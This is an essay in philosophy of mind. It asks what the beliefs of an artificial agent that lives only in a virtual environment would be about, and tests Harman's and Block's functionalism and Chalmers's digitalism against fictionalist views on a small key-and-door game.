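# Virtual worlds as the outside world of an artificial agent's mind

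## Long and short functional roles, and the virtual worlds in question

Functionalism is the view in philosophy of mind that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its role in the system that has it. Some functionalists hold that this role includes the things a thinker perceives and acts on, as well as what goes on inside the thinker, so a belief about water involves water. Many artificial agents are an awkward case for this view because they perceive and act only inside a virtual environment, a computer-run setting that takes in an agent's actions and returns observations. If such an agent has anything like beliefs or desires, what outside things do they involve? The answer depends partly on how far a functional role extends, which philosophers debated in the 1970s and 1980s with human beings in mind, and partly on what a virtual environment contains.

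Pain is the standard illustration of functionalism. In the deliberately simple version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, unless a stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. Any creature with a state that plays this role is in pain, whether the state is the firing of certain nerve fibres in a human or something inorganic in an android. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and it allows functionalists to take artificial minds seriously. Hilary Putnam's early version of the doctrine described a mind by a machine table, a set of instructions of the form "if the machine is in state S₁ and receives input I, it goes into state S₂ and produces output O". Someone's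 belief that it will rain might then be a state that, combined with the state of wanting to stay dry, leads them to take an umbrella after looking at the weather report. A state's functional role is the whole pattern of its actual and possible causes and effects. Ned Block's *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997) includes in this role the effects a thought would have had if the stimuli or the other states had differed.

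A machine table lists a machine's inputs and outputs, but not where the inputs come from or what the outputs do once they leave the machine.

### Roles that include the world

Gilbert Harman argues in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics* that concepts get their contents from their functional role in a person's psychology, and that this role must be understood as "involving relations to things in the world, including things in the past and future". He calls the rival view, on which a role is wholly internal, "solipsistic". He puts "nonsolipsistic" in parentheses because he thinks there is no other workable way to conceive of a role, which makes the word redundant.

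Harman's essay, reprinted in *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind* (1999), gives everyday examples. A concept is the concept of red partly because it is involved in perceiving red objects. An animal has a concept of food because it can recognize something as food and then treat it as food by eating it. Logical concepts such as "and" are the exception, because their role consists entirely of relations to other thoughts.

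Harman accepts that there is a true account of a system's inner workings, but his main argument is that this account isn't enough to understand the system. Take a program with three possible inputs, A, B and C. Input A leads to output X, input C leads to output Y, and B has no effect. Someone could know all this without knowing that the program controls an air-conditioner. A temperature above 72 degrees Fahrenheit normally produces A, one below 68 produces C, X turns the cooling on and Y turns it off. A radio receiver is a clearer example. Many currents flow in it, including leaks and short circuits, and only someone who knows that the receiver is there to pick up broadcasts can tell these from the currents that matter.

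He also makes the stronger claim that, without constraints from outside, we could take a pane of glass to have Albert Einstein's functional organization. This seems to go too far, because a functional role includes what a state would cause under other inputs, and it is hard to see how a pane of glass could have dispositions anything like Einstein's. The radio argument requires only that there be a difference between a system that works and one that has gone wrong, and that this difference depend on what the system is for.

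Harman extends the treatment to artefacts. A radar aimer receives radar echoes from enemy planes, calculates where the planes will be, and points the guns there. We say that it represents the positions of planes, even when the guns miss. We say the same of an aimer on a laboratory bench, unconnected to any radar or gun, because we imagine it with the right connections. This description depends on the normal context, the environment in which a state usually does its job. Harman adds that if we had a different idea of the normal context, we could not describe the device as representing planes.

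### Block's traveller

The names for the two kinds of role come from Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*. Roles of Harman's kind are "long-armed", because they extend to things outside the thinker. Block's own are "short-armed" and stop roughly at the skin. A short-arm role starts from the stimulation of the sense organs, or from the signals that the sense organs pass on, and it ends in bodily movements or, for a brain without a body, in the output of the motor cortex. (In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* the same labels mark another contrast. There a short-armed role covers only moves from one sentence or thought to another, and perception and action already make a role long-armed. Block's usage is the one that matters for virtual environments, since his line falls between the agent and its surroundings.)

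A short-arm role cannot by itself settle what a thought is about. The best-known argument for this is Putnam's (1973) Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, and may even contain a duplicate of each person here, except that the liquid people there call "water" is XYZ instead of H₂O. Nobody can tell the two liquids apart at normal temperatures and pressures. An Earthling and their duplicate have the same inner workings, respond alike to the same stimulation and make the same movements. Yet the Earthling seems to think about H₂O and the duplicate about XYZ.

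Block accepts this. On his two-factor theory, meaning consists of a short-arm role and a separate relation of reference to the world. He leaves open how to explain the second factor; either a causal theory of reference or a theory of truth conditions would do. The short-arm role still helps fix reference, because it determines what a word would refer to in each setting where the thinker might have grown up. For example, if the duplicate had grown up on Earth, the duplicate's word "water" would refer to H₂O.

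Reference needs the outer factor, but the inner factor is worth keeping because it explains what people do. Suppose Block and his duplicate notice that their trousers are on fire, think that the pool in front of them holds what they call water, and jump. One explanation seems to cover both jumps. Block also imagines a tour bus half full of Earthlings and half full of Twin Earthlings, with no relevant differences in their genes or in any stimulation that ever reached their bodies. The Earthlings believe that water is wet, while the Twin Earthlings have no beliefs about water. A psychologist who counted this as a psychological difference and tried to explain it would have to name a factor that has never altered a protein or a synapse in anyone on the bus, which Block compares to action at a distance.

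Harman replies to this style of argument with an example in which Charles pushes Bob out of a boat and Bob drowns. Bob would have drowned whoever had pushed him, but an inquest still has to establish that it was Charles, so the narrowest explanation is not always the relevant one. Both men have a point, because which explanation is relevant depends on what needs explaining. What happens inside the two jumpers explains why their legs move identically, but not why one ends up in water and the other in XYZ.

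Block uses the traveller case to argue directly against Harman. A resident of Earth flies to Twin Earth, lands in a body of XYZ, knows nothing of the difference, and radios home, "Surrounded by water." If the role of the traveller's word "water" includes whatever the traveller is currently perceiving and acting on, it now includes XYZ, and the message is true. On Putnam's account it is false, because the word still refers to H₂O and there is none nearby. Harman agrees with Putnam, so he cannot let a long-arm role change from minute to minute with the traveller's surroundings.

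Harman appeals instead to normal context. The normal context for the traveller's thoughts about "water" is Earth, where those thoughts have usually functioned, so for now they are about H₂O and the message is false. If the traveller stays, the normal context can change, and after a while it becomes right to interpret the thoughts as being about XYZ. Harman admits that any date for the change is somewhat arbitrary. He also considers a person whom random quantum events assemble in outer space, a duplicate of both an Earthling and that Earthling's twin, who is rescued by a passing spaceship. This person's "water" thoughts are about H₂O against an Earth background and about XYZ against a Twin Earth background, and Harman admits that nothing settles which background to use. Anyone who wants to apply the idea to software will have to say which context is normal for a controller that learned in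 a simulator and now runs a robot.

To Block, Harman's account looks like a theory of reference under another name. Normal context is one device of that sort, and Block finds others. Someone who knows nothing that distinguishes elms from beeches can still use "elm" to refer to elms, and Harman handles this by counting the word's role in experts' minds as part of its role in the speaker's mind. Someone who overhears a conversation about Aristotle and gets nearly everything wrong can still refer to Aristotle, but the role would then have to run back from speaker to speaker across more than two thousand years. Block says that if we "chop off" whatever part of such a role lies outside the skin, a short-arm role remains. If the part removed is some familiar theory of reference, his position and Harman's differ only in words, and he leaves it to Harman to show otherwise.

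Harman's text answers this objection, although he was responding to Hartry Field and Brian Loar, who had proposed similar divisions. He says that there is "no natural border between inner and outer". One could draw it at the skin, the nerve ends, the central nervous system or some central part of the brain. He also argues that one cannot describe most inner roles without mentioning the outer ones. A creature that bites into wax fruit has made a mistake only because the concept's function concerns real food, not whatever looks like it. This does not quite defeat the objection, because Block can accept that people discover an inner role through the outer one and still insist that they can then describe it separately. Harman and Block still disagree over whether the inner part makes sense alone. Block later described Harman's position in much those terms, as having most of the machinery of a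 two-factor theory without a commitment to a separable inner aspect of meaning.

The boundary between an agent and its environment is easier to find in software than it is at the skin, because a program that acts in a virtual environment usually has a written interface that specifies its inputs and outputs. Engineers still choose where to put that interface. A routine that shrinks each image before the network receives it can sit on either side, so Harman's complaint about borders still has a little force. The larger question does not depend on whether the long-arm or the two-factor theory is right, because both require something outside the agent, either to complete the functional role or to be what the agent's states refer to.

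### Games, physics simulators and sandboxes

Harman and Block were thinking of people with oceans and trees around them. Envatment is the condition of a mind whose inputs and outputs all run through a computer instead of ordinary surroundings. The usual example is a living brain in a vat, with a computer wired to its nerves. Putnam later argued that such a brain could not truly think that it was a brain in a vat. An agent that lives entirely in a virtual environment would also be envatted, if it has a mind, though it has no vat or nerves. Harman says we make sense of an envatted brain by picturing it inside a person who has ordinary surroundings. This is harder to do for a network that has only ever had surroundings supplied by a computer.

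Virtual environments differ in how their contents relate to things outside the computer. Each has a simulator, a program separate from the agent, that stores and updates the environment in which the agent acts.

The designer of a game invents both its contents and its rules. The contents may be keys and dragons, or falling coloured blocks that imitate nothing in particular, and nobody counts it as an error if a character can carry forty swords. A physics simulator, by contrast, has to match the physical system it represents. It stores positions, velocities, masses and coefficients of friction, and uses equations of motion to calculate where each body will be a fraction of a second later. Engineers use such programs to train a controller before they risk an expensive robot, so it is an error if the simulated leg is lighter than the robot's leg.

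A software sandbox is a computer system that its operators have closed off from other systems, with its own files, accounts and programs. An agent there types commands or clicks on buttons and reads what comes back. A text file in a sandbox is a real text file, which another program could open. Other contents may be stand-ins, such as a mailbox of letters that a developer made up for a test. The kinds of virtual world also overlap. Many games calculate the motion of their objects with the same sort of equations as a physics simulator, and a sandbox can have a game installed in it.

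### A key and a door

A very small game can show where long and short functional roles differ. The board is an eight-by-eight grid, and the agent must carry a key to a locked door. The simulator stores the key as a record that gives its identity number as 17, its position as column 3, row 5, and its status as not held. The door's record lists 17 as the key that opens it. The agent stands next to the key, in column 2, row 5.

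A routine in the simulator reads the records and draws an image of 64 by 64 pixels, with a block of 8 by 8 for each square of the board. The contents of record 17 make the block at pixel columns 24 to 31 and rows 40 to 47 (counting from zero) yellow. The agent, a neural network, receives the image as 12,288 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, and computes a score for each of six actions: four moves, "pick up" and "open". It returns the number of the highest-scoring action. Suppose this is 4, the number for "pick up".

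The simulator takes the 4, checks that there is a key on a neighbouring square, and changes the flag in record 17 from "no" to "yes". Then it redraws the board. Because the flag is now "yes", the drawing routine makes the key's old square grey like the floor and puts a yellow corner on the agent's square. The network receives this image next, and the scores now favour a move towards the door. When the agent gets there and returns the number for "open", the simulator checks the flag in record 17 before it opens the door.

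Suppose that training has left the network with an internal state, K, which arises when there is a yellow patch on the floor. K raises the scores for moves towards the patch and, when the agent is beside it, for "pick up". K may have too few connections to count as a perception or a desire, since functionalists require many, as the pain example shows. But if K is even a candidate, it has a functional role, and we can say where that role ends.

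K's short-arm role consists of its relations to the 12,288 input numbers, the single output number and the network's other states. Its long-arm role also includes causes and effects outside the network. Record 17 causes the yellow in the image, the agent's 4 changes the flag in that record, and the changed flag later opens the door. The short-arm role explains why the network returned a 4, but an explanation of why the door opened has to mention the record.

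The same division shows up in symbols. Write w for everything the simulator has stored, m for the agent's internal state, o for the image and a for the action. Then one cycle consists of three steps:

o = D(w)

(m′, a) = A(m, o)

w′ = U(w, a)

D is the drawing routine, A is the agent, U is the simulator's rule for updating its store, and primes mark the values after the step. The middle line is a machine table in the old sense, and it fixes every short-arm role in the agent. Fixing the long-arm roles also takes the other two lines.

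A programmer could create a computer version of Twin Earth by rewriting the simulator, with a different data structure in place of a different liquid. The new version would have no record for the key. It would keep a list of sixty-four codes, one for each square, with 5 as the code for a square with a key on it, and a separate count of the keys the agent is carrying. Every possible sequence of actions would yield exactly the same images as before. So w, D and U would change, but A would not. Each state of the network would have the same short-arm role in both versions, in possible as well as actual cases.

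Putnam's verdict on water does not carry over easily. If the far end of K's role is whatever the simulator stores, then K concerns a record in one version and a code and a count in the other, although neither a player nor the network could ever detect the difference. Some will accept this, just as they accept that "water" refers to XYZ on Twin Earth. Others will take it as a sign that the far end must be something the two versions share. Both versions produce the same picture, which is all the network ever receives. Both also present a player with the same key, though there is no metal key anywhere in the machine, which suggests a key that exists only in the game's story. A sceptic could add that the network and the simulator may run on one computer and only exchange numbers, so it is unclear why any of this should count as outside the agent. It therefore remains open whether, when the network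 returns its 4, the far end of K's role is the record, the picture, a fictional key or nothing at all.

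## The view that virtual objects are real digital objects

David Chalmers, the best-known defender of the record view, argues in *The Virtual and the Real* (2018) that virtual reality is a sort of genuine reality. He defends virtual realism, the view that virtual objects really exist and virtual events really happen. He prefers a version called virtual digitalism, which adds that virtual objects are digital objects, such as data structures. On this view the yellow key is record 17, or something close to it, and K's long-arm role ends at a real thing inside the computer. His main opponents are virtual fictionalists, who think the key exists only in a fiction that the computer helps people to imagine.

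The word "virtual" can make the view sound contradictory. In *Le virtuel et le réel*, the French version of the same lectures, Chalmers explains that the word can mean "almost but not actually", as in a virtual tie in an opinion poll, or "computer-based", as in a virtual library. He uses the second sense, which leaves open whether virtual things are real. He doesn't require a virtual world to be immersive, so games on a flat screen and the key-and-door game both qualify.

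### The arguments, run on record 17

Claus Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, rejects digitalism but gives a compact restatement of Chalmers's arguments for it. One starts from causal power:

1. Virtual objects cause things, including virtual events and users' experiences.
2. Digital objects are what really cause those things.
3. So virtual objects are digital objects.

In the key-and-door game, record 17 does everything the key seems to do. If a programmer changed the record's position to column 6 while the game was running, the yellow would jump to column 6. If the programmer reset the flag to "no", the door would stay shut, even if the agent had picked up the key. So if the key has any effects, it is hard to see what the key could be other than the record.

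Chalmers regards causation between virtual objects as real. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), he argues that virtual germs in the computer really do cause virtual disease in the computer. He was replying to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had suggested that people who lived in a simulation would be right about most things but wrong about causes, for example in believing that germs cause disease.

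As Beisbart points out, the argument presupposes that there are virtual objects with causal powers, although Chalmers thinks it has some force even if there only seem to be such objects. Someone who denies that there is a key can still agree that the record turns the floor yellow and lets the door open. The argument therefore supports the claim that if the key causes anything, it is digital. This is weaker than virtual realism, but it may be nearly enough for our question about artificial agents. Both sides can accept that record 17 exists outside the network and acts on it, whether or not they call the record a key.

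The argument from perception reaches the same conclusion by another route:

1. We perceive virtual objects.
2. The objects we perceive are the causes of our perceptions.
3. Digital objects cause our perceptions of virtual objects.
4. So virtual objects are digital objects.

K arises partly because of what record 17 contains, but the drawing routine and the 12,288 numbers in the image are also causes of K. Similarly, in ordinary sight, light and the retina both help to cause the perception of an apple, but nobody sees their own retina. So the argument needs a rule for deciding which cause is the thing perceived. One possible rule is to pick the cause that explains the most over time. An image lasts for a single step, whereas record 17 explains the yellow on the floor, then the yellow corner on the agent's square, and finally the open door. This rule favours the record over the image, but the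 argument does not itself include it.

Chalmers also argues that perception in virtual reality need not be illusory. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A perception is illusory only if things are not as it presents them.
2. Experienced users perceive virtual things as virtual. They see a virtual cat, for example, as having the virtual property of being grey.
3. The virtual cat really has that property, because virtual greyness is whatever aspect of the data structure produces the grey appearance.
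4. So an experienced user's perception of the cat is not illusory.

He compares this with the way we see things in mirrors. Someone who is used to mirrors doesn't see their reflection as a person standing behind the glass.

The network that plays the key-and-door game doesn't represent its key as virtual, so it isn't an experienced user in this sense. But it also lacks the novice's assumption that there is a metal key nearby. K could still be wrong inside the game. Suppose the designer paints a floor tile yellow but creates no corresponding record, and the network walks over and returns its 4, but nothing changes. A digitalist can call this a mistake, like that of Harman's creature when it bites into wax fruit. That verdict assumes that K is about keys, since K would be accurate about the tile if it were only about yellow patches.

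### An agent raised in a game

The arguments so far have mostly concerned people who put on a headset and later take it off. A trained agent may never have been outside its virtual world, which makes it more like a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat. Putnam argued that such a brain doesn't use "tree" to refer to trees, because it has never had causal contact with them. Its word is causally connected to processes in the computer, so it refers to those, and many of the brain's beliefs may then be true.

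Chalmers agrees that the brain's beliefs may be true but finds this argument inconclusive. Reference may require a causal connection, but that requirement doesn't settle which causal connections are enough. Chemists once used "phlogiston" to name a substance that they thought burning things gave off. They had plenty of causal contact with fires, but the word still referred to nothing.

Chalmers's own argument does not rely on the theory of reference. Suppose someone discovers that they have always lived in a matrix, an artificially designed computer simulation of a world. According to Chalmers, they have learned that beings outside their space and time created their world, that computation underlies its physical processes, and that their own mind lies outside it and exchanges signals with it. Many religious people believe something like the first claim, some physicists take the second seriously,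 and Descartes held a view like the third. None of these claims implies that there are no tables. The person should therefore conclude that tables are made of bits, and they can keep most of their ordinary beliefs.

An obvious objection is that a simulation of a physical process is not a physical process. Chalmers replies that any computation detailed enough to simulate space and time could turn out to be what underlies real physics. If it could, he adds, it makes no difference how the computation is implemented or whether its makers intended a simulation. Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his 2022 book, defends the same step with a shorter argument:

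1. Photons are whatever plays the photon role.
2. If we are in a simulation, digital entities play the photon role.
3. So if we are in a simulation, photons are digital entities.

Much of this applies to the key-and-door game. Programmers created the board, its processes are computational, and the network that chooses the actions is nowhere on the eight-by-eight grid. Chalmers mentions a similar case from artificial life, a field that studies simulated creatures, where the rules behind the creatures' "mental" processes can be quite separate from the rules of their environment. He writes that if such creatures became scientists, they would correctly believe that their minds lay outside their physical world. The photon argument also has a counterpart in the game. For the agent, the key is whatever shows up as a yellow patch, can be carried and opens the door. Record 17 fits this description,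 so for the agent the key is record 17.

A matrix in Chalmers's full sense would need an element for every particle, so the board doesn't qualify. But he also considers a cruder simulation that stores only the shapes, positions and colours of large objects. People who lived in it would have true beliefs about tables but false beliefs about atoms. An agent with no beliefs about atoms would avoid those errors, so the crudeness of a game is less of a problem for the agent than it would be for us.

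One could also accept everything Chalmers says about lifelong simulations and still resist extending it to the virtual worlds that people visit for an hour, because a visitor's idea of a key comes from metal keys. Chalmers says that someone put into a simulated Las Vegas casino yesterday, without knowing it, would be wrong to think they were in Las Vegas. A network trained only in the game has no earlier life for its states to be about, so in this respect it is more like the lifelong inhabitant of a matrix than any human player is.

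A more serious difficulty is that Chalmers's main argument is in the first person. It concerns what someone should believe if they accept that they are in a matrix, and the key network can't consider that question. We have to say from outside what the network's states refer to, so we need a theory of reference, which Chalmers managed without. His complaint about Putnam then applies to us. K has causal connections to the record, the image and the voltages in the memory chip, and causal connection alone doesn't determine which of them K refers to. The key's role narrows the options, because the agent can't carry an image to a door, but this only helps if K's own connections are rich enough to involve carrying and opening.

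Chalmers also requires that a simulation be connected in the right way to someone's experiences. Otherwise, he says, it is simply a simulation. If the agent has no experiences, something else has to take their place, and this may matter a great deal for his account of space. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, he holds that space is whatever plays the space role: things change location continuously as they move, nearby things interact more, and things at a certain distance tend to cause experiences of that distance. The row and column numbers in the game come close to meeting the first two conditions, since the agent moves one square at a time and can only pick up a key from a neighbouring square. Christopher Peacocke objects that the pitch of sounds could meet these conditions too. He thinks that even in a world where sounds affected only other sounds of similar pitch, pitch would not be a dimension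 of space.

Chalmers replies that if pitch also caused our experiences of location, we would say that it partly constituted space. He admits that the matter would be less clear if pitch played only the other roles. The same uncertainty applies to the rows and columns of the board for an agent that has no experiences, unless a functionalist allows states like K to stand in for experiences. I think a functionalist should be willing to try this, but Chalmers's own argument doesn't provide that substitute.

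Chalmers applies his view to AI in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), where he rejects the complaint that virtual surroundings cannot supply grounding, meaning whatever connects an agent's internal symbols to the things they stand for. Digitalism provides a possible reason to reject it. If an agent learns to use a symbol by handling a virtual cup, the symbol is connected to a real digital object. But that object is a virtual cup, so this alone doesn't connect the symbol to physical cups.

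### How many virtual objects are there?

Beisbart argues that once we accept digitalism for games, it is difficult to avoid extending it to scientific simulations. Cosmologists run simulations in which particles of dark matter start out almost evenly spread and then clump together under gravity to form galaxies. Data in the computer represent each clump. The clump has a virtual mass, it merges with other clumps, and a scientist can look at it on a screen, which is also how astronomers usually look at physical galaxies. The arguments from causal power and perception still apply, even though the scientist wears no headset and typically can't interfere once the program is running. So if virtual cats are real, simulated galaxies are too, and so are simulated quarks and simulated levers that have no mass.

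Beisbart then asks what counts as a simulation. A program can estimate the area of a shape by choosing points at random and counting how many land inside. We could describe this as throwing pebbles at a field, though people usually don't. If the computer contains virtual pebbles, we can create new objects by telling a story about any calculation. If it doesn't, because nobody tells the story, then whether virtual objects exist depends on how the user thinks about the program, which Beisbart finds weird. He prefers a theory with fewer objects, which needs only the images or the hardware processes that people treat as if they were cats or galaxies.

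How much these extra objects count against digitalism depends on what they are. If the key simply is record 17, digitalism adds nothing to the contents of the machine. The pebbles would be pairs of random numbers, which the program has to produce anyway. Beisbart's objection is much stronger if the key is something in addition to the record.

In *The Virtual as the Digital*, Chalmers (2019) answers Beisbart and several other critics by developing his account of digital objects and data structures. By a data structure he means the physical realization of an abstract pattern in a particular machine. He also accepts that many virtual objects depend partly on their users' minds. This concedes something to Beisbart, since what people think about a program can affect which virtual objects exist. But this dependence seems less strange given that ordinary tables may be similar. Something is a table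 partly because people treat it as one or designed it to be one.

His 2003 essay contains another reply to people who would count fewer objects. No precise part of the quantum wavefunction, the basic physical description of matter, is a chair. Anyone who rejects virtual chairs because no precise set of bits is the chair should therefore also reject the chairs in their house. This seems to answer the objection that virtual objects lack sharp borders, but it doesn't settle whether there are pebbles.

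### The key and the bits beneath it

There are good reasons not to identify the key with a particular set of bits. When the agent picks up the key, a bit in record 17 changes, but it is still the same key. Developers often rewrite a game for a different machine using different data structures, and players would say that both versions contain the same sword. In some online worlds, two people can see the same object at once even though the data on their machines differ.

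The relation between a statue and its clay suggests a solution. The clay constitutes the statue, but they are not identical, because the clay existed first and would still exist if someone squashed the statue flat. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker developed this into a general theory, on which a thing of one kind, in the right circumstances, constitutes a thing of a new kind with new causal powers. For example, a piece of painted metal beside a road, in a country with traffic laws, constitutes a stop sign, which can make drivers stop. On this theory, record 17 in the game constitutes the key without being identical to it. Chalmers's own view is close to this. In the 2003 essay he says that computational processes constitute virtual tables, and denies that a virtual table is identical to anything we could describe purely in terms of bits.

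This changes how we should describe the computer version of Twin Earth, in which a code and a count replace record 17. If the key is identical to its data, K is about different things in the two versions. Chalmers could still say that K has some content in common across them, because he holds that a thought has one kind of content that twins share, here roughly "whatever plays the key role", and another that depends on what actually plays the role. But if the data only constitute the key, K can be about a key in both versions, made up of a record in one and a code and a count in the other. I find this more plausible, because a player or the network could do the same things with the key in both versions.

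One problem with the account is that a statue is in the same place as its clay, whereas the key is at column 3, row 5 of the board and the record is in a memory chip. Defenders can point out that a charity isn't located wherever its members happen to be, even if its members constitute it. A larger problem is that the account makes the key something additional to the record, which is what Beisbart objected to. The identity version avoids this, but it is hard to reconcile with games that move between machines.

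The account also depends on what designers intend. On Baker's theory, an artefact is the kind of thing it is because someone intended it to have a certain function. A virtual key that looks like a pony is still a key if its designers made it to open doors. A door that nobody can open may be only a picture of a door. The key and door in the key-and-door game meet Baker's condition even if only neural networks ever play it, because a programmer wrote the rule that connects the key to the door.

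### Worlds with no record for the key

Some virtual environments have no such rule or record. A world model is a learned network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions, and it can replace the simulator if it is fast enough. It generates each new image from the latest action and recent images, including those it generated itself. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates worlds this way.

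Imagine a network of this kind, G, that has learned from recordings of the key-and-door game and works from the last fifty images and actions:

oₜ₊₁ = G(oₜ₋₄₉, …, oₜ, aₜ₋₄₉, …, aₜ)

As before, o is an image and a is an action, but t now counts the steps. The store w, the drawing routine D and the update rule U are gone. In the original game, tampering with the picture could mislead the agent but couldn't open the door, because the simulator checked the record. Here there is no record, so G relies on the pictures. If someone painted a yellow corner onto the agent's square in all fifty images, G would probably let the door open. The argument from causal power therefore now favors the stored images. The record and the picture were rival candidates for the far end of K's role, but in this world the picture has the effects that the record had in the original game.

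The case is stranger when the key is out of sight. Suppose the board is bigger than the image, so the agent sees only the part around it, and the agent walks away from the key. For about fifty steps, some of the stored images still show the key, and G can use them to draw it again if the agent comes back. After that, nothing in the computer shows that a key was ever there. If the agent returns then, G might draw bare floor, or it might draw a key because similar places in the recordings often had one. A digitalist would have little reason to call it the same key.

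Chalmers discusses a related case in which the makers of a matrix simulate only the area around a person and extend it when the person moves. He says the person's beliefs about nearby things would be true and those about distant things false. But the makers in his case keep a database of everything they have settled so far, whereas G's memory is only fifty steps long. The agent's belief that the key is still where it was could therefore be true after forty steps and false after eighty, although nobody has touched the key.

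Some world models carry forward a compressed internal state instead of past images. In these models, the best candidate for the digital object that is the key is a pattern of activity across many units that may also help encode the door and the walls. This needn't worry a digitalist much, since Chalmers never required a precise set of bits for each object. In his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, he also counts the distributed representations in neural networks as symbolic information, his term for structures of bits that encode facts.

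But a key with vague borders is different from no key at all. One way to tell them apart is to look for a pattern that an engineer could change to move or remove the key in every later image while the rest of the world stayed the same. Such a pattern would do what record 17 did, and a digitalist could say that it is the key or that it constitutes the key. If there is no such pattern, and different causes happen to produce each yellow patch, then there are only pictures of a key.

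An extreme case that Chalmers discusses supports a test of this kind. He imagines someone whose experiences are random and uncaused but happen to look orderly. He says this person has no external world, partly because their experiences of any one object have no common source. A generated world does much better in this respect, because G causes every image. But the images of a single object in it could still lack a common source, so the door might pass the test while the key failed.

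Generated worlds are harder to explain with the version of the constitution account that relies on designers' intentions. A user who asks for a room with a key may supply an intention, but G can also add a key that nobody requested. If that key reliably opened a door, it would function as a key without anyone having intended it to. The natural response is to drop the requirement of intention and require only the function. The key would then be whatever functions as a key in that world, as in the photon argument, and K could be about it for as long as G kept track of it.

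## The view that virtual objects are fictions

Virtual fictionalists can accept everything a digitalist says about how record 17 works. They deny only that there is a key. In their view, players imagine a key, just as readers of *Dracula* imagine a vampire, and the computer guides what they imagine.

Many fictionalists rely on the theory of make-believe that the philosopher Kendall Walton published in 1990. When a child talks into a banana as if it were a phone, the banana is a prop, a real thing whose features help determine what the players should imagine. Principles of generation are the rules that link a prop's features to what players should imagine. Robert Fraser's *The Social Reality of Virtual Worlds* (2024) gives an example from *Dracula*, where readers should imagine that a passage following the words "Mina Harker's Journal" comes from her journal and faithfully reports what happened.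 Walton defines a fiction as any object "possessing the social function of serving as props in games of make-believe", and *Videogames and the first-person* applies this definition to games.

Because the prop is real, players can be wrong about the fiction. Walton describes children who decide that the tree stumps in a wood count as bears in their game. A stump that none of them has noticed is also a bear in the game, so a child who says there are no bears behind the thicket may be wrong.

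Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman's *Virtual Reality: Digital or Fictional?* (2020) extends the theory to virtual reality. As Fraser explains their view, a virtual object either doesn't exist or exists only in the weak sense that someone is imagining it. In the key-and-door game, one principle of generation might be "where the floor has a yellow patch, imagine a key". Another might be "where the agent's square has a yellow corner, imagine the agent carrying the key". The image and record 17 are real props for imagining a key that exists only in the fiction.

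This gives an answer to the computer version of Twin Earth, where a code and a count replace record 17. A human player who switches between the versions sees the same images and follows the same principles, so they imagine the same key in both.

Fictionalism also copes well with two cases that Fraser raises against digitalism. Suppose *Super Mario Bros.* uses one data structure for the small Mario and another for the tall Mario who appears when he collects a mushroom. Players count one plumber, because the story is that he grows. If the story were that his taller twin takes over, they would count two, although the program would be the same. Fraser's other case is an online shooting game with a slow connection. One player's character shoots another's dead, but the victim shoots back before the update reaches the victim's machine. The victim is then dead on one machine and alive on the other.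 This is awkward for the view that a single real object exists on both machines, but not for fictionalism, since many stories contain contradictions.

Chalmers argues from causal power that virtual objects must be digital, because digital objects have all the effects. An example in Steffen Koch's *Chalmers on virtual reality* makes this argument look less decisive. Two friends dress up as Gandalf and Frodo and act out a scene, and a bystander shouts that Gandalf has just saved Frodo's life. Only the friend in the wizard costume really has Gandalf's effects on Frodo, but nobody concludes that the friend is Gandalf. Koch thinks the bystander is still making a real claim, that the friends are doing something that counts as a rescue in the story. A fictionalist can treat "the agent has the key" in the same way. It is true when the flag in record 17 is set to "yes", because that is how the computer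 has to be for the agent to have the key in the fiction.

Chalmers agrees that video games often involve fictions, but he says this is because people play roles in them, not because the games are virtual. When two people meet through their avatars in the online world Second Life, chat about the weather and go to a concert, he sees no fiction. Koch accepts that the conversation is real, but if it takes place in a virtual café, he thinks the café and the coffee are fictional. Chalmers's point about role-playing suggests that whether there is a fiction depends on what the players are doing, and players can be artificial agents.

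### What a virtual car leaves out

The game scholar Jesper Juul argues in *Virtual Reality: Fictional all the Way Down* (2019) that games and virtual reality always implement their source material selectively. A virtual car may drive well, but it usually can't run out of fuel and nobody can change its oil. If its developers added an engine, the engine would still have no chemical reactions, and if they added those, it would still have no atoms.

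Juul gives the example of a shooting gallery in a tutorial for Unity, a program for building games. Firing a laser in the gallery involves only two yes-or-no facts: whether the player has clicked and whether their gaze is on the target. A weak physical laser emits about 3 × 10¹⁶ photons a second. Juul generously assumes that a 2018 computer could do 10¹³ calculations a second, so even at one calculation per photon, it would have been about 3,000 times too slow to simulate the laser in real time.

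Juul concludes that every virtual object has fictional aspects, however much detail its makers add. He doesn't regard this as a defect, because leaving things out makes a game easier to understand, and players know that its objects serve particular purposes. In later user studies, he found that people took the properties of physical objects for granted but explored those of virtual objects in detail, and understood that the virtual ones were simplified designs.

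How much Juul's argument weakens realism depends on the kind of realism. In *What Is Real in Virtual Reality?*, Paweł Grabarczyk (2024) separates a weak thesis, that virtual objects are real because they are data structures in a computer, from a strong thesis, that some virtual Xs are simply Xs, as a virtual clock is a clock. McDonnell and Wildman also distinguish weak and strong versions of realism, and they reject both. Juul's argument doesn't affect the weak thesis, since a data structure exists however few entries it has. But it does challenge the strong thesis, because record 17 has an identity number, a position and a flag, but no weight, metal or teeth.

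Grabarczyk replies that Juul seems to demand a perfect simulation, when how good a copy has to be depends on what people want it for. His own standard is still quite strict. He thinks people would accept virtual objects as genuine if their environment were persistent and causally connected to the rest of reality. A virtual gun falls short because it works only on virtual targets, which come back when someone resets the computer. By this standard the yellow key is a toy key, since it opens one door on one board and is back on the floor in the next game.

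Juul also infers rather quickly that a virtual object is partly fictional because it lacks something the real object has. A toy car isn't partly fictional just because it has no engine. On Walton's account, it is fictional that the car has an engine only if the players should imagine one. A picture of a car may well invite human players to do this, because they know that cars usually have engines. A network that has never encountered a car outside the game has no such knowledge.

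### Dragons, doors and toys

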